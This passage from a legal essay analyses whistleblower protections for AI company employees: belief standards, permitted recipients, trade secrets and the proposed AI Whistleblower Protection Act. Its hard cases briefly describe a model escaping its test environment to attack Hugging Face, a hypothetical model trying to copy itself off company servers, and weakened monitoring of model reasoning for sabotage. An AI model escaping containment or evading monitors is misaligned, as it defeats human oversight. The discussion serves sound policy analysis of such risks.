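The Senate's reactor example suggests that the literal reading is too strict. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that reactor designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. If bad cooling made a meltdown ten times as likely as that limit allows, the chance in any one year would still be only about 1 in 1,000. The senators presumably still meant to protect the engineer. One way to make sense of this is to treat the defect itself as the danger, because the inadequate cooling system exists now, in a known place, even if a meltdown never happens. An AI employee would therefore do well to describe the defect before the disaster it could cause.

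Probability also depends on how many occasions one counts. If each release of a model carries an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 releases is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. *Chambers* offers no rule for choosing between the two figures.

A statute that set its threshold in expected deaths would treat the two reports alike, but anyone could meet the threshold by pairing an invented probability with a large enough death toll. For example, a 1 in 100 million chance of killing all 8 billion people comes to 80 expected deaths. The likelihood factor screens out such claims. A more sensible rule would let a very severe harm make up for a low probability only where the employee has some evidence for the probability, such as test results or a record of near misses.

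The table shows how the thresholds apply to both reports and to OnLabor's chatbot example, assuming that the 20 deaths come with no further serious injuries and less than $1 billion in damage.

| Threshold | 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths | 1 in 2 chance of 20 deaths | Chatbots that contribute to psychotic episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any risk-related concern | Covered | Covered | Covered |
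| Substantial and specific danger | Doubtful, unless the employee can point to an existing defect | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| SB 53's casualty and damage figures | Covered if the risk is "material" | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Belief that disclosure lowers the chance of a catastrophe | Covered if a report would help | Depends on whether 20 deaths are a catastrophe | Probably not covered |

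### What the employee must believe

An employee rarely knows for certain that a danger exists, and the law does not require certainty. Under the federal statute, she must "reasonably believe" that her information is evidence of a danger. She must actually have held that belief (the subjective test), and a reasonable person with the same information must have been able to hold it (the objective test).

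The clearest statement of what an employee must believe comes from *Sylvester v. Parexel International* (2011), a case about violations of law. Two employees of a company that ran drug trials had reported that colleagues falsified trial data. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation cases, held that an employee must actually believe there is a violation, and that the belief must be reasonable for someone with the same training and experience in the same circumstances. She doesn't have to prove the fraud, and she can report a violation that hasn't happened yet if she reasonably believes it is likely. Sarbanes-Oxley does not cover danger, but the same standard of belief can easily apply to warnings about it.

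For federal employees, the leading case on the objective half is *Lachance v. White* (1999). John White worked with the colleges that taught courses at Nellis Air Force Base. In 1992 he criticised new Air Force quality standards for those colleges as too burdensome, and his supervisor reassigned him for 120 days. The Merit Systems Protection Board found his belief reasonable because he knew the subject and colleagues in similar jobs agreed with him. The Federal Circuit reversed, warning that the statute "is not a weapon in arguments over policy". It asked whether "a disinterested observer" who knew the essential facts that White knew or could readily have found out could reasonably conclude that there was gross mismanagement. His colleagues' agreement was relevant but not enough to meet that test.

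White finally lost in 2004 because he had not reasonably believed that he was disclosing gross mismanagement, according to FindLaw's *White v. Dep't of the Air Force* (2004). The Federal Circuit's *Chianelli v. Environmental Protection Agency* describes how an administrative judge, relying partly on *Lachance*, also ruled against an EPA employee after finding that he disagreed with his managers solely over environmental policy. White's case concerned only gross mismanagement, but the Federal Circuit (2017) has since applied the disinterested observer test to every kind of disclosure the statute lists, including disclosures of danger.

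The word "could" in that test favours the employee, because her belief can be reasonable even if the observer might also have reached the opposite conclusion. "Readily ascertainable" favours the employer, because she can't avoid an inconvenient fact by declining to open a file. Expertise can help either side. In 2010 Chambers's experience in public safety supported her belief about the parkway. In an earlier case that *Lachance* cites, a Treasury examiner's experience counted against him, because he should have understood the clear rules he relied on. Ganz and Koch would compare the employee with a reasonable person of similar expertise. This could decide an AI case, since a security researcher may be alarmed by a log that means nothing to a layperson.

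Suppose a faulty script had marked 7 safe answers as failures, so the San Francisco researcher reported 8 failures in 100 when the true count was 1. If she had no reason to doubt the script, her report would still be protected, because she believed the figure and an observer with her information could have believed it too. If a colleague had emailed her about the fault before she reported, the observer would also know about it, and her claim would be much weaker. If she knew the true count and reported 8 anyway, she would fail the subjective half of the test.

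Employees usually see only part of what a company knows. If the law protected only correct warnings, an employee with strong but incomplete evidence would have to risk her job on facts her employer holds. The administrative judge in *Elkassir v. General Services Administration* noted that an employee need not prove actual wrongdoing. Federal Times' *Gross mismanagement or simple mistake* (2014) also reports the Board's view that a whistleblower does not need irrefutable proof. By contrast, someone who reports what she knows to be false takes a risk she could easily avoid and tells the recipient nothing useful.

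The railway law and the Illinois statute require "good faith" instead, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) note. If good faith means only honesty, these laws also protect a sincere employee whose warning has no reasonable basis. A researcher with test results would probably meet both standards, while someone who had passed on a rumour might meet only the good-faith standard. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers who want to cover more than violations could draw on the good-faith reporting of risks in cybersecurity.

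Ganz and Koch want the law to protect a disclosure regardless of the employee's motive, because employers often point to mixed motives to defeat valid claims. But the judges in *Lachance* expected the Board to consider personal bias and self-interest. A court could follow both by treating bias only as evidence about the employee's belief. A researcher who dislikes her manager may have exaggerated, but if the test results are as she described them, her dislike should not matter.

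### Four hard cases

Suppose each employee below works under a law that protects reports of a substantial and specific danger, and makes the report to someone the law allows.

Weak security around a model is probably the easiest of the four to bring within the law. An employee who says only that security is poor sounds like the EPA critic in the Senate report, and the complaint may be true of the whole industry. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that found it may be impossible without government help to stop well-resourced attackers, such as foreign states, from stealing models. William Saunders's account of access controls that hundreds of engineers could have bypassed is much more specific, because it identifies a flaw and the people who could exploit it. But it doesn't show what a thief could do with the model. An employee could fill that gap with evidence from an internal exercise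 in which somebody copied the model without setting off an alarm, and from tests in which the model gave real help with a serious crime. Outsiders can seldom supply either. According to Bommasani and colleagues, it is unclear whether leading developers use several recommended defences, including access controls and ways of detecting insider threats.

The break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case because the OpenAI model exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, which an employee could not have named in advance. But she could have reported that the company was testing a model's hacking skills in an environment it had not checked thoroughly. A court might find that specific enough, particularly if the model was already known to be good at hacking. A log of an earlier escape attempt would make her claim much stronger.

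A shortened test period, like the safety review that Microsoft allegedly skipped in India, is evidence of a poor process but does not by itself show that a model is dangerous. Suppose the company allowed eight weeks to test its last model and only two for a new, more capable one. If testers found the last model's most dangerous flaw in week five, the new schedule leaves out the period in which they found it. That is stronger evidence of danger, and an alarming early result that nobody had time to follow up would be stronger still. The employee could also cite the nuclear transport case, in which a safety process had been weakened but no accident had yet happened.

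The third case concerns a model whose reasoning has become harder to monitor. Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of deception or sabotage. A change in training can make the text harder to read or less reliable as a guide to what the model will do. An employee who warns about this is reporting the loss of a safeguard. Harm would follow only if the model misbehaved, the monitor missed it and the other safeguards failed too. If each of these had an independent 1 in 10 chance, the chance of harm would be 1 in 1,000.

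*Chambers* offers a fairly close comparison, since halving the patrols on a road also weakens monitoring. The court protected Chambers's remark about the patrols because accidents had already increased. It did not decide whether the law protected her broader remark that there were too few officers to guard the city's green spaces. The AI employee therefore needs evidence comparable to the accidents, and would probably lose without it. Suppose that the monitor used to catch 95 of 100 planted examples of sabotage and now catches 60. That is a measured decline, but still not evidence that the model will sabotage anything. If reviewers then found a real attempt that the monitor had passed as harmless, the employee's warning would no longer rest on a chain of guesses.

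An employee who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone has the weakest claim of the four, even though she describes the most substantial harm possible. With 8 billion people alive, her estimate implies 800 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 10 chance is not negligible. But she identifies no model, defect or date, and the federal statute protects disclosures of information, while a personal forecast barely counts as information. Her sincerity satisfies only the subjective half of the belief test.

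To qualify for protection, she would have to connect her estimate to something at the company. She might have results showing that a particular model tried to copy itself out of the company's computers, and evidence that the company plans to give that model wider access next month. Her claim would then rest on the results and the plan, and it would be about as strong if her estimate were 1%. If she had only her opinion, a company's promise not to punish criticism would protect her better than a statute of this kind.

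Experts disagree widely about such probabilities, and Hastings-Woodhouse expects this to make a substantial and specific danger difficult to prove. The disagreement mostly helps the employee show that her belief is reasonable, because if qualified people have reached her conclusion from the same evidence, a disinterested observer probably could too. She would still have to point to that evidence, since White's claim failed even though his colleagues agreed with him. But the disagreement also makes the danger itself harder to establish. She must reasonably believe that harm is likely, and if informed estimates range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, a judge may decide that the evidence supports only a belief that harm is possible.

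Researchers usually disagree less when a report concerns a particular defect. Those who differ about human extinction can still agree that a filter failed in 8 of 100 tests, and they may agree on what an attacker could do with the answers that got through. An employer could always find an expert who is less worried, but that would not defeat the employee's claim as long as a reasonable observer who knew the same facts could have shared her worry.

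## Who may be told, and what happens to confidential information

An employee with good evidence of a serious danger can still lose her legal protection by telling the wrong person or revealing too much. Most whistleblower laws name protected recipients, the people or bodies to whom an employee may report without losing that protection. An employee warns responsibly if she reports to these recipients in a sensible order and gives each only the confidential detail it needs.

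Suppose the San Francisco researcher wants someone to act on the 8 failures she found in 100 tests. Her manager needs the full records, including the requests that got past the filter, so that engineers can repair it. A regulator may need the same records to check her result. Newspaper readers need only the failure rate, the filter's purpose and the release date. Publishing the successful requests would help the people the filter is meant to stop. None of these recipients is likely to need the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief who had the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards.

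The order of recipients matters because nobody can take back confidential information once it is public. An employee who starts with her manager can still go to a regulator later, and then to a newspaper. But every step takes time and shows the employer which employee is likely to object. If a release is days away, or her manager is likely to hide the evidence, a fixed order may protect the company more than the public.

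### Managers and the board

A manager can often fix a problem faster than anyone else, and the information stays inside the company. During negotiations over the EU's whistleblower directive, a paper from the Council of the European Union similarly supported encouraging employees to report internally first because this helps resolve risks to the public early and effectively. A board has more power than a manager, since it can stop a release or replace the chief executive.

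The people who receive a warning don't have to agree with the employee. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had taken security worries to executives and the board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. They described overly broad access to internal documents and weak checks on some software tools. UA.News' *Працівники OpenAI роками попереджали про прогалини в безпеці* says the first warnings came before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and that some employees came to think managers cared more about competing with Google and Anthropic. One source said OpenAI moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems. The sources are anonymous and their accounts don't show what the board did with the warnings,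 but they suggest that an employee can reach the board and still wait years for a large change.

Internal reports can also leave an employee with less legal protection than she expects. Digital Realty Trust, a real estate company, fired vice-president Paul Somers in 2014 after he told senior managers about possible violations of securities law. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, he had not told the SEC and had missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. He therefore sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, which lets an employee go straight to federal court and recover double back pay.

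The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Somers in 2018. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information "to the Commission", and Somers had given it only to his employer. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg acknowledged that this reading "shields fewer individuals from retaliation than the alternative", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court, 9-0, Denies Bid to Expand Whistleblower Protections* (2018). But the Court thought this reading fitted the law's purpose, which was to get people to tell the SEC.

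An employee who reports both internally and to the SEC keeps her protection, even if the company punishes her for the internal report. The Supreme Court noted that about 80% of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2016 had reported internally first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018). Because that figure counts only award recipients, it leaves out anyone who, like Somers, lost their job before reporting to the SEC.

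The ruling leaves an employee without Dodd-Frank protection while she gives her employer the first chance to fix the problem. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to a supervisor at a public company, but it usually doesn't cover staff at a private AI company. If someone there suspects that her employer is misleading investors about safety, she would be safer telling the SEC before her manager or at the same time. A right to warn that covered only outside reports would create the same incentive to skip the manager.

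### Regulators and legislators

A regulator can demand documents, impose penalties and usually keep what it receives confidential, but it can act only within its powers. The SEC, for example, can pursue a company that deceives investors about its safety tests, but it can't delay a model merely because the model is dangerous. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could also receive warnings. It has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

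British law names more than 90 "prescribed persons", many of them regulators, to whom workers can report. A worker who goes to one must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, which is a higher standard than she would face in telling her employer. The government is asking whether this puts people off, according to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026). The extra condition makes some sense, since a mistaken report to a regulator can start an investigation. But it also makes the employer, who may be the source of the danger, the easiest recipient to approach.

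Legislators can question a company and change the law, though they can't order it to repair a filter. After OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC in 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley's staff spoke to the company twice and asked for records. Grassley (2024) then wrote to Sam Altman to ask how many employees had sought to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023 and whether OpenAI had let them, information an employee could hardly have obtained herself.

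Information sent to a legislature can spread further than the sender expects. The whistleblowers sent a letter to the SEC's chair and a copy to Congress, and The Washington Post reported in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* that it got the letter from Grassley's office. The letter was about employment contracts, and the whistleblowers may have welcomed the publicity, but a letter with technical details of a security flaw could have reached the press the same way.

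Two of the American laws that protect reports of dangers that break no law cover reports to a fairly wide range of officials. Federal contractor law, 41 U.S.C. 4712, lists members of Congress, inspectors general, law enforcement and officials who oversee the contract, as well as company managers responsible for investigating misconduct. New York's section 740 protects reports to a supervisor or a public body, although an employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to the public body. Neither law lists the press. The proposed federal AI bill has its own list of who may receive reports.

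### Independent experts and outside researchers

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* adds a recipient that these laws do not list, an independent expert organisation, but does not name one. Such an organisation could repeat a test, remove details that identify the employee, and advise the board or a regulator on how serious the risk is. It could also agree to keep the material secret and store it securely. But it could not stop a release unless a company or a statute gave it that power. The British government is consulting on a body with a narrower job, an Office of the Whistleblower that would pass reports to the right regulator, but the government's initial view is that Britain doesn't need one.

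An employee may be more tempted to take her concern to a researcher she trusts at a university or a safety organisation. The researcher might find a fault in her test within an hour, which would keep a false alarm from reaching a regulator or a newspaper. But the researcher may have no duty of confidentiality and nowhere secure to store her material, and the company can't tell who else has seen it. The employee also takes a large legal risk, because laws that protect disclosures to listed officials and supervisors don't cover disclosures to an outside researcher. CBS News reports that OpenAI parted ways with three researchers, allegedly for sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

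An employee can avoid much of the risk of disclosing confidential information by asking a general question. For example, an outside expert can explain how to test a filter for cybersecurity requests without learning which model she works on or how it performed. If the answer depends on the confidential results, she needs to ask someone to whom her disclosure would be legally protected.

### The press and the public

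Publicity can force a company to respond after managers and officials have refused to act, but it also gives competitors and criminals the information. Laws that protect public warnings deal with this risk in different ways. American law for federal employees restricts the public disclosure of certain kinds of information, while protection under European and British law depends mostly on what the employee tried first and how urgent the danger is.

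The leading American case is *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed its air marshals about a possible plot to hijack passenger flights. A few days later it cancelled all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. Robert MacLean, a marshal based there, asked a supervisor why, and learnt that the agency wanted to save money on hotels. He called the inspector general's office, where an agent told him there was "nothing that could be done". He then told a reporter. Members of Congress criticised the cancellations, and within 24 hours of the story the TSA put marshals back on the flights. The TSA fired MacLean in 2006, after he admitted he was the source.

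The Whistleblower Protection Act generally doesn't restrict whom a federal employee may tell about a danger, but it excludes disclosures "specifically prohibited by law" and information that an executive order keeps secret for defence or foreign affairs. TSA regulations prohibited MacLean's disclosure. The Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that a regulation is not a "law" for this purpose, since an agency could otherwise escape the Act by writing a rule against whistleblowing. The majority also held that the statute authorising the TSA to write its regulations was not itself a prohibition, though Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that it was.

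The government objected that secrecy would now depend on the judgment of each of the TSA's 60,000 employees, most of whom would not know all the reasons for a security decision. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Court called these concerns legitimate but left them for Congress and the President to address. Congress could exempt the TSA from the Act, as it has exempted the FBI and the CIA. The objection applies equally to AI companies, where an engineer may not know that another team has already added a second safeguard.

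The case also shows that the amount of detail in a warning matters. The government said the TSA would not have had to forbid a statement that marshals would be absent from important flights, as long as the statement didn't specify which flights. But the published story said that marshals would no longer cover cross-country or international flights. A vaguer story would have given a hijacker less to use, but Congress might have found it easier to ignore.

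MacLean had tried two internal channels first, but the Act did not require him to. His victory does little for most AI employees, because the Act covers only federal staff. Even a government scientist who tests AI models might not benefit. A separate criminal statute forbids federal employees to release companies' trade secrets without authorisation, and a court might treat that statute as a specific prohibition.

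The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* puts more weight on the order in which an employee tells people. Under Article 15 (*Public disclosures*), she may go public if she has reported to an authority, with or without telling her employer first, and no appropriate action followed in time. The authority normally has three months, which it can extend to six for good reason. Reporting only to the employer is not enough for this route.

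Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, an employee may go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that a breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible. She may also do so if an authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, perhaps because it is colluding with the company, or if reporting to it would expose her to retaliation. Without these exceptions, an employee who learnt of a dangerous release ten days ahead would have to wait until long after it had happened. But the Directive protects only reports of breaches of Union law, so a legislature creating a right to warn could copy its rules on who may be told, and in what order, but would have to drop that condition.

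British law is stricter in another way. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker who goes to a newspaper must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. She must usually also meet one of three conditions: she has already told her employer or a prescribed person, she expects retaliation if she does, or there is no prescribed person and she expects her employer to hide the evidence. A tribunal must also find that going to the newspaper was reasonable in all the circumstances. If the wrongdoing is "exceptionally serious", she doesn't have to meet any of the three conditions, but she must still show that her disclosure was reasonable.

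Suppose the San Francisco researcher tells her manager and the board about the filter, and both refuse to delay a release that is ten days away. She then tells a newspaper that the filter failed 8 of 100 tests, but does not reveal the requests that got past it. The table assumes that each rule applies to her and that she reasonably believes the failures are a serious danger to the public.

| Rule | Would it protect her? | Why |
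|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act (US federal employees) | Yes, unless a statute or executive order forbids the disclosure | She does not have to try other channels first |
| Article 15 of the EU Directive | Only if she suspects a breach of Union law and one of the exceptions applies | She has not gone to an authority |
| Employment Rights Act 1996 (Britain) | Possibly | She told her employer first, but the danger must fit the Act's list of wrongdoing and a tribunal must find her choice reasonable |
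| New York Labor Law 740 | No | The press is not a protected recipient |
| The open letter's fourth principle | Yes, if the company has no adequate anonymous process; otherwise unclear | She has not tried a regulator or an independent organisation |

### What a confidentiality agreement can forbid

Employees may contact some officials even if a contract with their company forbids it. SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding a person from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break the rule, according to eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*.

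The rule also applies to private companies. Cooley PubCo's *What does it mean to impede a whistleblower's ability to communicate* describes a settled case against a co-founder of NS8, a privately held technology company. The SEC alleged that he restricted an employee's access to the company's computer systems after the employee raised a possible securities violation with him.

The OpenAI whistleblowers relied on this rule in their complaints to the SEC in June 2024. Their lawyer alleged that the company's agreements barred staff from telling the SEC about securities violations and made them give up any whistleblower award, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024). Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the whistleblowers, said the agency had responded, but The Washington Post could not determine whether it had opened an investigation, and no outcome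 is publicly known.

OpenAI's later changes to its contracts would not necessarily protect it from a penalty over the earlier versions. In 2015 the SEC penalised the contractor KBR over a confidentiality statement that the company had already agreed to change. But recent penalties have been small. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) reports that the shoe retailer Foot Locker agreed that month to pay $148,000 because 148 former employees had signed agreements that waived whistleblower awards. A penalty of that size, $1,000 for each agreement, would have little effect on OpenAI.

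Rule 21F-17 also covers only securities law. A contract could not stop the San Francisco researcher from telling the SEC that her company had lied to investors about the filter. If the company had told investors nothing, the rule would not protect her if she told a newspaper, or even another agency, that the filter was weak. A court might still refuse to enforce her contract on public policy grounds, but she would probably find that out only after the company had sued her.

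### Trade secrets and lawful dangers

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A filter's design or the results of tests on an unreleased model could qualify. Federal law makes an exception for whistleblowers in 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), which GovInfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* reproduces. A person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer is immune from liability under federal and state trade secret law if she does so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". She may also include the secret in a court filing under seal.

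Employers must mention this immunity in any contract with an employee that covers confidential information, or refer to a policy that explains how to report violations. An employer that doesn't may lose the right to extra damages and legal fees if it sues that employee. The immunity does not excuse an employee for breaking into files she had no permission to open. Because it covers only trade secret law, her employer could still sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

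The words "violation of law" impose the illegality requirement again. If the researcher's company had misstated the filter's failure rate to customers, she could suspect unlawful deception and send her test records in confidence to an official at the Federal Trade Commission, with immunity. She would have no immunity for sending that official the same records if the company had promised nothing. Consulting a lawyer would also be less safe in the second case. She could argue that she was investigating whether the company had broken a law, but the statute requires her to suspect a violation already.

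If a statute protected only an employee's job, the company could not fire her for reporting a lawful danger, but it could still sue her for disclosing a trade secret. A legislature that wants a right to warn to cover technical evidence would also have to extend trade-secret immunity to reports of danger.

Criminal prosecution is less of a threat. Theft of a trade secret carries up to 10 years in prison, but a prosecutor has to prove that the accused meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and knew or intended that this would injure the owner. Someone who gives test results to a regulator to prevent an accident would rarely meet both conditions, though someone who sells them to a competitor might, even if they describe the sale as a warning.

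### When other processes "have failed"

The open letter's fourth principle would protect employees who go public after other processes have failed. Unlike the third, it has no condition about trade secrets, so its protection depends heavily on what counts as failure and who decides.

MacLean's case is easy because both people he approached refused to act and the cancellations were due to end within weeks, too soon for a slower process to have helped. A harder case is one where a board answers the researcher's report with an eight-week review when the release is three weeks away. A sensible test would treat a process as failed if it can't reach a decision before the harm may occur, even if everyone is acting in good faith.

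A board may also examine the evidence in time and disagree with the employee. Suppose it knows that a second safeguard blocked 7 of the 8 requests that got past the filter. The process has then worked, even though the board rejected the warning. If every rejected warning counted as a failed process, the fourth principle would let employees go to the press whenever they disagreed with the board. But if the board's decision were always final, a reckless board could silence staff by rejecting every report. This is a good reason to have a regulator or an independent organisation review rejected warnings before employees go to the press, because it can check whether the board's explanation is true.

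Neither the employee nor the company is well placed to have the final word on whether the company's process was adequate. The employee may not know what has happened since she reported, and the company has an interest in defending its own process. A court could decide afterwards, but the employee needs to know whether she is protected before she speaks. Deadlines like the EU's help, because a company's failure to reply by a set date is evidence that anyone can check.

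The researcher may still judge wrongly. She might hear nothing for three weeks and go to a newspaper, unaware that the board had postponed the release two days earlier. On a literal reading of the fourth principle, the company could punish her because the process had not failed. Article 15 has a similar weakness. An employee who fears an imminent danger needs only reasonable grounds for her belief, but one who relies on a failed report has to show that "no appropriate action was taken". A fairer rule would also protect an employee who reasonably believes that the process has failed. The company could easily have prevented the researcher's mistake by telling her about the postponement.

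That rule would protect her job, but it could not make the information secret again. If she had published only the failure rate, her mistake would have embarrassed the company and perhaps worried its customers, but with the successful requests, criminals could have tried them on any other product that used the same filter. It therefore makes sense to forgive an honest mistake about failed processes more readily when the warning reveals little, and to expect an employee to be much surer before she publishes details that others could use to do harm.

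## How the proposed federal act would protect an employee

The main attempt to write a right to warn into US federal law is the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Longterm Wiki names the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu as sponsors of the companion House bill, H.R. 3460. The act would protect people in private companies who report a serious danger from AI, and would award them double their lost pay if their employer fired them for it. How well it would protect them depends on a few phrases in its definitions and on a procedure borrowed from aviation law.

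### Whom the bill covers

The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. It applies to any person or company in commerce that pays them for their work, not only frontier developers, so both an engineer at OpenAI and a radiographer whose hospital uses a faulty AI system could rely on it. It also forbids retaliating through the terms of "post-employment", which matters because an AI company can shut former staff out of a share sale. OnLabor considers the bill better than California's SB 53, partly because it covers more people.

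In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment, S.Amdt. 6115, to the annual defence bill. S. 1792 already covered current and former independent contractors when Grassley introduced it, although Sayidali and colleagues write that the amendment strengthens the bill by extending it to contractors. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) had counted contractors among the people the bill protects in a critique from a month earlier, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

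The act leaves a larger gap for outside testers. Suppose a researcher works for a non-profit that evaluates a company's unreleased model under an unpaid partnership. She finds that the company has reported only its favourable results, and she tells a regulator. If the non-profit fires her, she can bring a claim because it pays her, but she has no claim if the company cuts off her access to the model, because the company never paid her.

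Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone whom a company gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a precedent. Two senators who had written its whistleblower section complained that the Labor Department read it so narrowly that over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress corrected the wording in 2010. Sayidali and colleagues also want to help academics who probe AI systems on their own. A provision for these academics would be harder to draft, since Sayidali and colleagues accept that a company may have fair grounds to suspend someone who breaks its terms of service.

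### Which warnings it protects

An employee could report a security weakness, a breach of federal law, or a failure to deal with a danger. The employee would need only a reasonable belief that the conduct falls into one of these categories.

The bill defines an "AI security vulnerability" as a security lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system. The employee doesn't have to show that harm would follow or that the company has ignored the problem. William Saunders's account of engineers who could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls fits this definition almost exactly, even though it doesn't show what a thief could do with the models.

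The definition does not cover the case of the model that broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face, because the danger there was what the model did to another company's systems. It may also leave out a model that was state of the art two years ago, even if a thief could still do harm with it.

The bill calls the other two categories "AI violations". One is any violation of federal law, including regulations, connected with the development, deployment or use of AI. This covers much more than the federal statutes on securities or fraud, but it excludes state law. An employee who learnt that her company was breaking SB 53 would have to rely on state law unless the breach also fitted another part of the bill. Gitau and colleagues note that the states are regulating AI faster than Congress, and would have the bill also cover violations of state laws that concern AI.

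The other kind of AI violation is "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. This clause makes the bill a right to warn, because the danger need not involve a broken law. The description of the danger closely follows the statute for federal employees, but Gitau and colleagues found no precedent in federal whistleblower law for the words about the company's response.

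These words could weaken the claim of the San Francisco researcher whose filter failed in 8 of 100 tests. Suppose she tells her manager about the failures and recommends a delay, and the company fires her the same afternoon. The company could argue that she reported a danger, not a failure to respond to one, because it had not yet had time to respond. Her claim would be stronger if she had waited two weeks, watched her managers do nothing and then complained. On this reading, the earliest warning, which is the most useful to the company, gets the weakest protection. She would answer that the company was about to release the model with the fault, and that she reasonably believed this was an inadequate response.

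Suppose the company then adds a second filter that stops 2 of the 8 requests. It could call that an appropriate response, a term the bill does not define. Gitau and colleagues warn that employers could use even a cosmetic response as a defence, and that the employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response. That somewhat overstates her burden, because she would need only a reasonable belief in each. But she may know little about her managers' plans, so she will usually have weaker evidence for her belief about their response than for her belief about her own test.

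The sponsors may reasonably have included the phrase to limit protection to cases where something has gone wrong, since testers look for dangers all the time and companies repair many of them without a dispute. But a company that is repairing a fault has no good reason to punish the person who reported it, so it would lose very little if Congress struck the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend.

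An employer could also argue that a popular chatbot falls outside the act's definition of AI. The definition is broad but excludes any "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", such as a word processor. The more natural reading is that a chatbot is itself an AI system, rather than a product that contains one.

### Who may receive the warning

An employee could report a problem to her supervisor or to anyone else at the company who she reasonably believes can investigate or deal with it. She could also go outside the company to the Attorney General, a regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. She could choose any of them first, so the bill would avoid the result in Digital Realty, where Paul Somers lost his Dodd-Frank protection because he had told only his managers.

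The bill may not protect reports to some recipients. A company could say that an outside director on its board does not "work for" it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, began without regulatory powers, so an employee who took her results there might have to argue that it is a "regulatory or law enforcement agency." Gitau and colleagues want the bill to list state regulators and state attorneys general, though the present wording may already cover them because it does not limit that term to federal agencies.

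The bill does not protect reports to the press, to outside researchers or to the independent expert organisation that the signatories of the 2024 letter wanted. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting an employee who goes public in any of three situations:

- she has already reported through other channels, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time;
- she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious;
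- she reasonably believes that other channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

This protection would not cover classified information. Letting employees go directly to the public has been called unprecedented in the United States. That is closer to the truth for private companies, but it overlooks federal employees such as Robert MacLean, who won at the Supreme Court after going to a reporter. The exception for feared retaliation could be very wide, because most employees with an unwelcome warning have some reason to fear retaliation.

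### From dismissal to remedy

Suppose the researcher's report qualifies, and the company fires her and says her work was late. She would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* identifies OSHA, part of the Labor Department, as the agency that would receive it.

An employee has 90 days to file this complaint. The bill doesn't set that deadline itself but adopts the procedure in 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), part of a statute that protects airline workers who report safety problems. The bill gives her years to sue in court, but she can sue only after she has complained to the Labor Department. An employee who first hears of her rights four months after her dismissal might therefore be too late both to complain and to sue.

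The aviation statute also supplies the burden of proof. The employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal, meaning that it was more likely than not one of the reasons. The company can still win if it proves by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway. If the decision-maker thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired her for late work, the company loses.

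In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee need not prove "retaliatory intent" under this test. Trevor Murray, who wrote research on mortgage securities for the bank UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports, and UBS fired him soon afterwards. A jury awarded him about $900,000 under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the same burdens of proof. An appeals court then threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove such intent.

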